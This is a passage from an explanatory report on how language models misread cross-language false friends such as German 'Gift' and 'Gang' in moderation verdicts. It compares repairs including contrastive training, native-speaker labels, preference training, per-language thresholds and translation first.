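Zhang and colleagues used a loss of this type on word pairs from bilingual dictionaries, which improved the results of their merged vocabularies, particularly on inference and on finding relevant passages. They adjusted only the embeddings, which is not enough for a homograph such as *gift*, because its single embedding can't move towards *poison* in German texts and towards *present* in English ones. The training would have to act on the later layers, where the two uses already differ.

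Published experiments that train a model this way on false friends and then test its verdicts are hard to find. The false-friend items in SemCog Bench and StingrayBench could supply some of the training material, but a model trained on them could no longer be fairly tested on them. The training would also have to include cognates. Otherwise the model could learn to treat every look-alike as a false friend and answer "False" to almost everything, as BLOOMZ did.

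Broader training that doesn't target individual words can also help, as it did with the Malay dilemmas in *MET*, though it is unknown whether it improved the model's interpretation of any particular word.

### Labels and preferences from native speakers

Developers can also have native speakers label texts in the target language with the correct verdicts, then train the model to predict those labels. Bokaei and colleagues' hate-speech models did far better on German posts after training on German than after training on English, but nobody has measured how much of that gap is due to look-alikes.

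Ordinary samples contain few examples of any one word. If *Gang* occurs in one comment in 2,000, then 10,000 labelled comments include about five, perhaps none of them in a sentence the model would misread. Choosing comments that contain risky words is far more efficient, but it won't help with slurs that speakers disagree about. Local labels also don't guarantee a fair model, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found with their multilingual model trained on German reviews.

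In preference training, speakers compare two answers to the same question instead of labelling texts. They might see "She did something kind" and "She tried to harm him" as answers about *Sie hat ihm Gift gegeben*, and choose the second. Training then makes the chosen kind of answer more likely. One common version first trains a scoring program so that the probability of preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

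$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of 88%.

A model trained on labels or preferences may learn the right answer without learning what the word means. It could treat every German sentence containing *Gift* ("poison") as sinister, including one about a "Gift Shop". Native speakers will also reward answers that fit their customs, such as when it is rude to say *du*, and learning those customs doesn't repair a value error. Greater agreement with native speakers therefore can't show how many misreadings the training has fixed.

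### Why a threshold can't fix one word

Systems that produce a score can use a separate cut-off for each language, such as a higher one for German in Perspective. Native speakers label a sample in each language, and the developer or user picks the cut-offs that give every language the same rate of false alarms.

This works if the score is too high by the same amount for every text. Write the score as

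$$y = t + b + e_w,$$

where $t$ is the score the text should get, $b$ is a constant offset for the language and $e_w$ is an error caused by the word $w$. Suppose that a system removes English comments above 0.60 and that $b$ is 0.10 for German. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| German comment | Correct score | With the offset | With offset and word error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat without a look-alike | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
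| Threat involving *Gift* | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Gruff complaint about a *Gang* (corridor) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Friendly remark | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With only the offset, a threshold of 0.60 wrongly removes the complaint, and raising it to 0.70 classifies every text correctly. Once the word errors are added, the complaint scores higher than the threat containing *Gift*, so any threshold low enough to catch that threat also removes the complaint. Changing the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't repair an error that puts a harmless text above a harmful one.

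### Translating before judging

A system can translate a German text into English before judging it. The translation "She gave him poison" no longer contains the German word "Gift", which looks like the English "gift", and the model probably judges best in English. Anyone who can send text to a model can do this.

However, the translator must read the word correctly, and Cahyawijaya and colleagues describe false friends as a major obstacle for machine translation. If it writes "She gave him a gift", the judging model can't detect the mistake, because it receives a clear English sentence. Badanin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which conventional translation systems failed on 40 to 50% of a set of ambiguous words, and a 2023 study in which very large language models matched or beat the best translation systems. The second study used English words chosen for having many meanings, so neither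 result predicts how often a current model would mistranslate a German comment.

A translation can also create a collision that the original didn't have. If an Arabic post calls the victims of a road accident *shuhada*, the plural of *shaheed*, and the translation says "martyrs", the judging model may classify the post as praise when the original expressed grief. Similarly, the Italian exclamation *porca puttana* can come out as an insult to a woman. A translator that keeps the tone and drops the literal wording avoids this, but it might also soften a real insult.

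Translating everything exposes every text to these risks, including the great majority that contain no risky word. In Skórski's sample of Polish translations, 1.5% had errors. If half of those errors changed the verdict, translation would spoil 0.75% of verdicts, more than the 0.5% that interference spoiled in the first section's example. It makes more sense to translate only texts with listed words, judge both versions, and have a person review those where the verdicts differ. As with translated dilemmas, matching verdicts may still be wrong.

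### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Acts on | Main cost or risk | Nearest evidence | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entries for clashing words | Vocabulary | Word lists, language labels, new training | Predictability of words | Developer |
| Vocabularies by language or group | Vocabulary | New training; look-alikes usually merge again | General task scores | Developer |
| Entries shared by meaning | Vocabulary | Can build in collisions | General task scores | Developer |
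| Reading bytes | Vocabulary | Longer input; spelling still shared | Toxicity scores, without a controlled comparison | Developer |
| Changing the spelling | Vocabulary | Unfamiliar text; may create look-alikes | General task scores | Developer; a user at some loss of accuracy |
| Naming the language | Reading | Almost none; fails on mixed text | No direct test known | Anyone |
| Supplying a definition | Reading | Word lists; wrong or distracting notes | Hate-speech detection, for words ambiguous within one language | Anyone |
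| Adding context | Reading | May change the verdict for other reasons | Tests of word meaning | Anyone who has the context |
| Training on contrasting sentences | Reading | New data; may teach distrust of cognates | Alignment of dictionary pairs | Developer |
| Native speakers' labels | Verdict | Annotators; few examples per word | Overall hate-speech scores | Developer |
| Preference training | Verdict | Annotators; mixes meaning with local norms | No direct test known | Developer |
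| Threshold for each language | Verdict | A labelled sample; can't fix single words | Overall toxicity scores | Anyone who receives a score |
| Translation first | Verdict | New errors and collisions | Overall toxicity scores; translation quality | Anyone |

Someone who can only send text to the model should probably start by putting a definition of the listed word before the text that contains it. If one text in twenty contains a listed word, having the model judge those texts both with and without the definition would add only about 5% to the number of requests. A person who speaks the language can decide the cases where the two verdicts differ. The comparisons also produce a record of which words cause trouble, and words whose definitions never change a verdict can come off the list.

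The choice of repair depends on whether the model misreads the word. If a test of meaning shows that it takes *Gang* for a group of criminals, training on contrasting sentences addresses the mistake directly. If it correctly identifies a *Dose* as a can but still judges the sentence too harshly, more training on the word's meaning may not help, and training on labelled verdicts for sentences with *Dose* is more likely to work. Changing the vocabulary makes sense mainly for a developer who is about to train a new model anyway. Even then, only separate entries for the clashing words would keep *Gift* and "Gift Shop" apart, and these require a program that can identify each word's language.
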